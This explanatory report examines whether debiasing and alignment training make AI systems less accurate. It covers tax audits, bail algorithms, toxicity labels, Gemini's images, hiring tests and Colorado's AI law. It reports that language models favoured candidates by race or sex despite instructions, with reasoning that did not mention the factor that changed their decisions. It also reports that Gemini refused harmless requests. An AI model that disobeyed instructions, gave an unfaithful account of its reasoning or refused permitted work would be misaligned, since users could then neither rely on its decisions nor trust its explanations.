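The target explains only part of the gap. Choosing returns by actual overclaims produces a gap of 1.1 percentage points, while choosing them by predicted overclaims produces one of 1.75, so prediction errors add to it. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some of these errors arise because birth certificates more often lack the father's name when the child appears on a Black taxpayer's return.

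Ordinary audits would have been a poor source of labels for this work. The IRS conducts most audits of these claimants by post and generally disallows the credit if nobody replies. But failing to reply doesn't prove that someone was ineligible, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Random audits are better, but they are expensive and burden people who did nothing wrong. Even a thorough examiner can miss hidden income, though mostly among the very rich.

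### Near-random assignment of judges

A court can't release defendants at random to see who commits another crime. But many courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose that, among judges with comparable defendants, 24% of the people released commit misconduct when the judge releases 70% of defendants, 27% when the judge releases 80%, and 30% when the judge releases 90%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 33% for all defendants, including those whom judges detained.

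In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied this method to 595,186 cases before 268 bail judges in New York City. They estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct (miss a court date or be rearrested) if released. Among those actually released, the rates were only 27% and 34%. An algorithm that didn't use race recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimated gap by 1.2 points, so the missing outcomes had little effect on the fairness measure.

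Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that a conventional risk score was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential. One reason was that, at the same potential, Black defendants more often had a past felony conviction. For each input, the researchers estimated the difference between Black and White defendants with the same potential and subtracted it from Black defendants' values. The new model had no gap, and its squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

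Arnold and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but the fairness adjustment didn't produce the gain. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone reduced the error by about 12.5%, and removing the gap then increased it slightly. Someone who compared only the first and last models would wrongly attribute the improvement to debiasing.

The method requires that assignment is close to random, that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient judges. In New York, some judges released at least 85% of people, so the line didn't have to extend far.

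More importantly, the method fills in missing labels but doesn't correct wrong ones. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate that 62% of the racial gap in judges' release rates remained among defendants with the same misconduct potential. They acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could raise measured misconduct, which their comparison holds fixed by design. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the method counts the extra arrests as real risk.

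### Outcome tests

An outcome test checks for bias in decisions by comparing what happened afterwards. If a judge is equally strict with two groups, the riskiest people released from each should be about equally risky. However, it is easier to measure the risk of the average person released, who may be very different from the borderline one.

Comparing misconduct rates among released defendants can give the wrong answer about whether a judge is biased. Suppose group A has 80 defendants with a 10% chance of misconduct and 20 with a 35% chance, while group B has 50 defendants at each of 10%, 20% and 35%. If a judge releases everyone, the misconduct rates are 15% in A and 22% in B, so the judge looks lenient towards B despite treating the groups alike. If the judge instead detains the B defendants who have a 35% chance of misconduct but releases the A defendants with the same chance, the rate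 is 15% in both groups, and the bias against B doesn't show.

When cases are assigned to judges almost at random, comparing strict and lenient judges can help to find the borderline cases. Suppose strict judges release 70 of every 100 defendants and 20% of those released commit misconduct, while lenient judges release 80 and 22% of those released do. That makes 14 cases of misconduct for the strict judges and 17.6 for the lenient ones. If the lenient judges release everyone the strict ones would, the ten extra defendants account for the additional 3.6 cases, a rate of 36%. An analyst can compare that rate between groups of defendants.

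Even then, Arnold and colleagues point out, the test misses accurate statistical discrimination, in which a judge treats race as a correct signal of average risk and so detains some low-risk people because of their group. Using a model, they found both this kind of discrimination and racial bias in New York. An outcome test also depends on the outcome label. If police are quicker to arrest released defendants from B, the borderline people in B will look riskier than they are, and a judge who is too strict with them may appear fair.

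### How wrong would the labels have to be?

A sensitivity analysis calculates a result under a range of assumptions about the labels. In the example of 4,000 people, the recorded data and both models stay the same while the assumed share of missed positives in B changes.

| Share of B's true positives missing from the record | Effect of the constraint on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1.25 points |
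| 10% | none |
| 25% | +2.5 points |
| 40% | +6.25 points |
| 50% | +10 points |

Recorded accuracy falls by 1.25 points in every row. To defend the constraint on grounds of accuracy, the developer needs to know only that the record misses more than 10% of B's positives, not the exact error rate. A modest sample with better labels might be enough to show that.

The table assumes that the record misses B's positives at random. If all the missed positives were among the 500 people whom the constrained model still rejects, the constraint would lower accuracy by 1.25 points no matter how many there were. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the total number of errors can therefore be badly misleading, and the analyst should also vary which people are mislabeled.

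In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) used a sensitivity analysis to study biased labels in tools that predict reoffending. They found, according to Li and colleagues, that even small biases in the labels can make such a tool perform differently by race. The earlier estimate of how unequal arrests would have to be to explain the whole gap in violent rearrests in Broward County was also a sensitivity analysis.

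The same approach works for missing outcomes. If a lender approves 60% of applicants and 90% of them repay, the repayment rate among all applicants must be between 54% and 94%, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Assuming that they would have repaid at between half the approved applicants' rate and the full rate narrows the range to between 72% and 90%, but the true rate could fall outside this range if the assumption is wrong.

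### Models of human labelling

When labels are human judgements, an analyst can ask several people to label the same items and study their disagreements. Chew and colleagues tested their 2026 framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months after giving those answers, the annotators reviewed everyone's, including their own, without knowing who had given them.

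Chew and colleagues analyzed the same annotations using two definitions of a wrong answer. When they counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the consensus, errors varied much more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When they instead counted an answer as wrong if the person who gave it later rejected it, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items).

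One proposed way to choose between these definitions is to look at which annotators accept each other's answers. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, there is probably one correct answer that is sometimes hard to find. If certain annotators consistently accept each other's answers and reject other people's, the two groups are probably applying different standards, and a majority vote would hide this difference.

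Neither approach can detect a mistake that every annotator makes. In the framework, a label depends on the sum of the item's true value and the error that the item causes in all annotators, so disagreement between annotators can't separate the two. Li and colleagues cite research in which annotators disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as toxic, although speakers of the dialect did not understand them that way. If every annotator misreads a tweet the same way, the model will treat it as an easy item with a correct label. Correcting this again requires outside evidence, in this case from people who speak the dialect.

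### Wrong measurement or wrong target?

People who call a label biased may mean that someone measured a quantity wrongly, or that the model should predict a different quantity. In the tax study, a careful audit can usually establish whether a claimant overclaimed a credit, but whether the IRS should pursue overclaimed credits or all unreported tax is a policy question. Even if both amounts are recorded perfectly, pursuing one can lead to the opposite racial gap from pursuing the other.

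Evidence helps with the choice of target. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Pursuing all unreported tax would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, though the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. But someone who cares most about improper benefit payments could accept these figures and still prefer the old target. The high audit rate for this credit dates from a 1997 political bargain in which the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in exchange for keeping the credit's funding.

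"Need" and "merit" lead to similar disputes. Researchers can show when accurate hospital bills are a poor measure of illness, but not whether a care programme should go to the sickest patients, those who would benefit most, or those whose emergencies cost the most. Likewise, suppose one college applicant scored 80 in both of the last two years, while another rose from 50 to 75. If the scores are correct, further testing won't reveal which applicant has more merit, because the college has to decide whether it values attainment or progress.

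If the two sides would still disagree with perfect measurements, at least part of their dispute is about values. The institution's legal purpose may narrow the choice of what to predict, as it does for New York's bail judges, who must release most defendants while limiting misconduct. But a model isn't distorted merely because it predicts something other than what a critic would have chosen.

### Checks for a claim about a debiased model

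Someone who reads that debiasing made a model more or less accurate could work through these questions in order:

1. What counted as a correct prediction in the test? If it was the recorded label, the result concerns recorded accuracy only.
2. What is the model supposed to predict, and do the two sides agree on that? If they don't, compare the models separately on each target.
3. How does an outcome enter the record? Look for people whose outcomes nobody observed, and for steps at which a doctor, police officer or manager used judgement.
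4. What did the developer change? If the developer repaired the data and added a fairness constraint at the same time, ask for the effect of each.
5. Is there a better label for a random sample, or something close to it, such as random audits or near-random assignment? Check that its errors are unlikely to repeat those in the record.
6. Do the label errors differ by group, and do they fall on particular kinds of people within a group? The second question matters because a constraint can equalise group rates and still choose the wrong people.
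7. How do the original and debiased models compare on the better label, in each group?
8. If no better label exists, how large would the errors have to be to reverse the claim, and is there any independent reason to think that they are that large? Without one, the claim remains unproven in either direction.

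## Has alignment training made language models less accurate about groups of people?

Some attempts to make AI systems fairer have made them less accurate about groups of people, and others have corrected errors. The clearest example of lost accuracy is Google's image generator in February 2024. It is hard to say how much alignment training has reduced or improved language models' accuracy, because the main tests on questions about groups did not compare the same model before and after that training.

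Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Alignment training then shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, ratings from people or other AI systems, or written principles. Critics, including US officials, say that alignment training distorts models, but people who make this claim often don't specify what the models are being distorted from.

### Four standards

One could judge an aligned model's answers against the base model's text predictions, the facts, the user's request, or the preferences of the people who rate the answers. These standards often conflict. For example, if a novelist asks for a speech in which a bigoted character makes false claims about a group, a model that writes it meets the request but contradicts the facts, and raters may mark the speech down as offensive.

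A base model is trained to match how often things are written, which can differ from how often they are true, so it isn't necessarily neutral just because nobody has tried to correct it. Suppose two groups commit equal numbers of burglaries, but newspapers are twice as likely to report a burglary by the first group. A base model that predicted the newspapers perfectly would attribute two thirds of burglaries to the first group. The next word in the training text is the recorded label the model learns from, and here it is biased in the same way as an arrest record.

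Alignment training seems to have made GPT-4 more accurate than its base model on TruthfulQA, a test in which the wrong answers are appealing falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did much better after alignment training with human ratings. For instance, it answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, contradicting the proverb. OpenAI did not check whether the alignment data included the test questions, so some of the gain could be memorisation.

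Rater approval is a recorded label too. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers raters will like, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. In theory, the best result gives answer y to question x with probability proportional to

P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model is equally likely to make a true and a false statement about a group, and raters like the false one better because it sounds kinder. If its reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the trained model makes the false statement about 7.4 times as often as the true one. If raters instead mark down a false stereotype by the same amount, the true statement becomes 7.4 times as common. Whether the training distorts or corrects the model therefore depends on whether the raters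 were right.

### Toxicity labels and dialect

Raters have misjudged text in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter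 datasets.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown the problem. The first classifier matched the recorded labels for 94% of African American English tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned ones. It probably scored higher on the African American English tweets because annotators had labeled most of them offensive, so a classifier could do well by flagging nearly all of them.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels depended on what annotators knew by asking new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who were told nothing about dialect said African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. The rate fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Random labeling errors would not produce such a drop. The 30.1% figure may still be wrong, because some workers may have avoided calling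 tweets offensive so as not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were White.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) then compared ways of repairing a classifier trained on the larger of the two collections. One method trained it to rely less on dialect. Another kept only a third of the training data, chosen from the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify. The researchers also tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite African American English tweets in White-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect.

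| Method | F1 on recorded labels | Dialect tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training to rely less on dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest tweets only | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

(F1 is the same combined score as in the earlier tests with simulated bias, but here for toxic tweets only. The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race.)

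Relabelling lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, so a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly leaving a harmless tweet unflagged. The drop in wrongly flagged tweets is easier to interpret. If annotators mostly erred by labelling harmless tweets in the dialect as toxic, then the tweets they labelled harmless really are harmless, and flagging fewer of them is a real gain in accuracy.

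Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. The researchers advise against using this relabelling method in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English.

These were classifiers rather than chatbots, but a developer who used one to filter training text or reward a language model would pass its errors on to that model. The language model would learn to avoid a dialect, and its measured toxicity would fall. Correcting the ratings first would make the aligned model more accurate about what people mean, even if it scored worse against the uncorrected ratings.

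### Gemini's images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app found that it drew people of various races when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers. It also added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Within days of the examples spreading online, Google stopped the app from generating images of people, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

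Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan accepted that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

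The pictures of soldiers were historically false and did not show what users had requested, so they were wrong regardless of any dispute about labels. The refusals also did not give users what they had requested, but they contained no false claims.

If a user asks instead for a picture of a person walking a dog, no fact determines that person's ethnicity, so a single picture can't be inaccurate about it. A thousand pictures can misrepresent dog walkers if they all show White people, but the right mixture depends on whether the user means dog walkers in Oslo, in Lagos or worldwide. Google's adjustment was defensible for requests like this, but applying it to German soldiers was like imposing demographic parity on groups whose base rates really differ.

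Gemini is the clearest case of debiasing making a system's output false. It is weaker evidence about alignment training, because the fault was in an image feature built on a separate model, Imagen 2. Raghavan referred only to "tuning", which could mean further training or just instructions added to users' requests. A language model behind such a feature could still describe German soldiers accurately.

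### Recognising real differences between groups

A text model can make the same kind of mistake by denying a difference that exists. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that most fairness tests encourage this. It classifies 32 of 37 earlier tests for language models as rewarding identical treatment of groups. It introduces eight sets of multiple-choice questions, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't.

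Four sets concern facts: the religious make-up of countries, which groups are over-represented in an occupation, US discrimination law, and which religious groups have a stronger case for asylum. One legal question describes a synagogue hiring an executive director to plan its policies, and the correct answer is that it may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four sets depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

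Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between groups, N the number on which it should, and W the number on which it distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Then

difference awareness = A/N

contextual awareness = A/(A + W)

If a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly treats the groups as different in 200 of the other 1,000, its scores are 60% and 75%. A model that always answers "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness, though it would do well on many older tests. Random guessing scores about a third on both measures.

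The researchers tested ten aligned models between September and December 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 95% on the older fairness tests but rarely scored above 75% on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then tested three of the larger models with four debiasing prompts from earlier research added to the questions. One prompt states that it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. In nearly every case the prompts lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation answered that neither sex was when prompted to be fair. The main exception was the asylum set, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both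 groups.

This loss of accuracy is real, and the prompt caused it, since nothing else changed. However, the prompts had a much larger effect on the value questions, where a lower score means that the model departed from the benchmark's values. Someone who rejects those values would not call that an error. Wang and colleagues recognise this and advise against averaging the eight sets. Only the four factual sets can be used as evidence of factual distortion.

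The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of alignment training. All ten models had already been through it, so their low scores could come from that training, the base models or the difficulty of the questions. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also made them differentiate between groups when they shouldn't. The models apparently couldn't reliably identify when group membership matters, and no general instruction fixed this.

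### Hiring recommendations

Hiring tests measure the opposite mistake, treating people differently when the user has asked for equal treatment. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

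The warnings worked with simple prompts, and the four open models in the main comparison showed racial gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

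The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they were prompted to reason before answering, but returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning did not help detect it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning did not mention either in any of those cases.

The résumés include no record of how well anyone would do the job, so these tests can't measure true accuracy. The models should instead be judged on whether they did what the user asked. Users had told them to ignore race and sex, but the models gave different answers to applications that differed only in those details. That is a clear failure even if you think employers ought to favour under-represented groups, because the employer in the test had not asked for that.

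Alignment training may have caused the gaps, since raters who punish bias against Black people and women might push a model too far the other way. The consistent direction of the gaps fits this explanation, but Karvonen and Marks did not test the corresponding base models, so the gaps could instead have come from the text the base models were trained on. They did rule out the praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture as the cause, since removing it left gaps of similar size. Other researchers have found smaller effects, including a large study, cited by Karvonen and Marks, with gaps of only 1 to 2 points. Karvonen and Marks also note that their own tests lacked proper job descriptions. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

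Karvonen and Marks could reduce the gaps by editing the models' internal activity. A model represents a résumé as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and race and sex correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. If u is such a direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the method replaces each vector v with

v − (v·u − b)u

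For example, if vectors for White candidates average 4 along the direction and those for Black candidates average 2, every vector is set to 3 along it. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1.

This second round of debiasing made the models follow the user's instruction more closely. But it also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. The answers to MMLU questions do not come from records of how people treated different groups, so the 3.7-point drop is probably a real loss of accuracy.

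### Confidence after alignment training

The best before-and-after evidence of harm from alignment training concerns models' confidence in their answers. The GPT-4 report found in 2023 that the base model's probabilities for its answers were highly calibrated on a set of MMLU questions, and that later training made them much less calibrated. Research since then has found the same problem in many other models.

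Calibration can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right, and a base model gives that answer 70% of the time. The model is correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If training rewards only correct answers, the best strategy is to give the likelier answer every time. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now appears certain of answers that are wrong 30% of the time. Training to predict text doesn't produce this overconfidence, because its scoring rule penalises a model for giving an answer too much probability.

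Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions. They collected 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many aligned models were overconfident. In one family of models, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on people's preferences between answers did not.

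Alignment training is not the only cause of poor calibration. Base models also became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, though they were usually underconfident. A base model's confidence is a good guide only where its training text is mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, for example, because it consists of common human misconceptions.

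Some of the lost calibration can be recovered. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small base models to adjust the confidence of aligned ones. This cut GPT-4o's calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 21.2% to 7.0%. Alignment can also make a model's answers more sensitive to how a question is worded, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found when comparing the aligned version of Llama 2 with its base model.

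Developers have little reason to fix poor calibration if nobody measures it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that standard training still degrades calibration, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. This research shows that alignment training can make models overconfident, but none of it concerns groups of people in particular, so it provides no evidence that models have become slanted towards one group.

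### Truthfulness and political lean

Political questions are harder to judge because many of them mix facts with values. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training a model only for truthfulness would make it lean left. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, popular misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left.

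Readers might take the models' left lean to mean either that left-wing statements are more often true or that the supposedly factual training data had a political slant. Fulay and colleagues looked for such a slant and found political content in about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others. They removed that content before training, and the models still leaned left.

Writing style is another possible cause. If false statements in the training data and right-leaning statements in the test both used "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To check, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain that result. On the other three collections, its scores did not match those of the larger models.

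The pattern across topics doesn't fit the idea that the models were only detecting truth. When the general lean is combined with the separate figure for each topic, right-leaning statements scored 0.23 lower on labour unions and 0.07 lower on climate change, but 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes. Climate change is the topic where science most clearly contradicts some political positions, yet the lean there was much smaller than on unions. Whether unions are good for a country depends partly on evidence, but also on how much workers' pay matters to someone compared with other things.

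The test statements could also be responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and it may have made one side's statements sound more factual. Alternatively, the base models may already have associated scientific language with left-wing views, and truthfulness training may have strengthened the association. Fulay and colleagues did not find the cause. It would help to separate the factual claims in each pair from the value judgements and score them independently. If the lean appeared only on well-supported factual claims, it would be a sign of accuracy, but accuracy could not explain a lean on pure value judgements.

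Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three leaned left. They cite earlier research in which base models moved left after further training. Rater approval may have caused some of that shift. But since a base model's politics come from whatever people happened to write, we can't tell from the shift alone which version is closer to the truth.

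When a question has a factual answer, such as the share of women in an occupation, researchers can compare a model's answers with statistics before and after alignment training to see whether they became more or less accurate. Moral questions, such as whether the death penalty is just, can't be checked this way. For tasks that depend on values, Chew and colleagues allow each annotator a separate true label, so annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. If a developer averages these ratings into one reward, the model may represent some people's views better than others'. People can reasonably object to that, but an accuracy test can't settle the objection because it concerns representation.

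A third property is even-handedness, which researchers can measure by giving a model matching requests from the left and the right, such as the best case for and against a tax cut, and comparing the quality of the answers. It is separate from accuracy, because a model could pass this test while giving equal support to both sides of a settled factual question, and an accurate model could fail it by writing a weaker essay for the side its raters disliked.

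## Do anti-discrimination laws force AI models to give false outputs?

Laws against discrimination rarely require an AI model to give a false output, though they can pressure a company to produce one. The US government argues that some state laws force models to produce false results, and its main example is a Colorado law that never took effect. The argument holds when a company secretly shifts its estimates away from well-measured outcomes, but not when the original score is based on a faulty proxy, because changing the score can then make it more accurate.

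### From chatbots to state law

In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), President Trump criticized an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", a phrase quoted in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order applied to language models that the government buys, not to the models that lenders or employers use to make decisions about people.

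In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump wrote that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order gave no example of such a result. It assumed that some state laws "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides them.

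The FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Both commissioners voted to seek public comments, and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. Nobody seems to have reported a final version or a lawsuit against it since, but there has been little coverage, so its current status is uncertain. Courts generally review only final agency actions, so a lawsuit against the draft would probably have been premature.

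### What Colorado required

Colorado enacted its original law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects, tell people when a system was helping to decide their case, and explain unfavourable decisions.

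Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Trump's order quotes the last four words but leaves out "unlawful", which changes the meaning, because disparate-impact law allows unequal results when a company has a sufficient justification. Colorado's law did not set approval rates for any group or specify what a model should predict. It did exempt systems used to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which allowed companies to favour some groups in recruitment but didn't require them to.

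The AI developer xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). On April 27 the court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the case.

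Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, weeks before the original was due to take effect on June 30. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the replacement as lighter and focused on disclosure. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the court's order might delay enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because an AI company could still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way.

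No company has yet had to comply with either version, so nobody can point to an output that Colorado's law made false.

### The argument in five steps

The FTC's case against such laws comes down to five claims:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the most accurate output possible.
2. The output is most accurate when the company does not steer it towards another goal, such as equity.
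3. A law against disparate impact requires companies to steer outputs, or at least pressures them to.
4. A company that steers outputs without telling users deceives them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
5. A state law that requires this conflicts with federal law, and federal law prevails.

The FTC defends its claims about promises and deception at some length, but it mostly assumes that unsteered output is the most accurate and that avoiding disparate impact means departing from that output. Evidence about biased labels is directly relevant to both assumptions.

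### Do companies promise accuracy?

Some companies explicitly promise accuracy. According to PPC Land, the FTC cites Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Few people dispute that the FTC can act against such advertising claims if they are false. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the libertarian-leaning think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and lists earlier cases, including one in which the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. A promise of accuracy can therefore include a promise that the product works equally well for different groups.

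The FTC also finds an implied promise in the sale of any problem-solving tool. Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that this extends deception law from what companies say about their products to how they design them. As evidence that people trust these products, the FTC cites a finding that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without checking them. PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. Even if the figure is right, people may skip checking because little depends on the answer rather than because they trust it. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

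Promises to chatbot users are also weak evidence about the products that Colorado regulates. The customers for hiring and lending models are employers and lenders, who must obey anti-discrimination law themselves and probably expect the model to help. Evidence of what these customers were promised would be in the vendor's contract and sales material, not in advertisements for Claude or Grok.

### Is the unaltered output the accurate one?

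The law firm ZwillGen objects in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that an AI system has no unaltered output. It argues that developers have to build accuracy by choosing training data, correcting the model's answers and deciding when it should express uncertainty. This is a good objection to treating a base model as neutral, and alignment training did improve GPT-4's score on a test of common misconceptions. But it doesn't refute the FTC's argument, because one can still compare the accuracy of two versions of a model even if neither is unaltered.

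The FTC asks whether a company has deliberately made its system's answers worse to serve some other goal. For some questions, "worse" has no clear meaning. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. An enforcer could not show that either list was the accurate one.

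The test can work for a prediction, but its result depends on the labels. Suppose a model trained on repayment records estimates that 30% of a group of 1,000 loan applicants will default, and the vendor lowers the estimate to 20% to make approvals more equal. If the records are right and 300 of the applicants would default, the vendor has replaced a true estimate with a false one, as the FTC fears. But if a loan servicer wrongly listed many of the group's repayers as defaulters, and only 200 of the applicants would default, the vendor has corrected the estimate. In both cases, the lower estimate would look less accurate when checked against the records.

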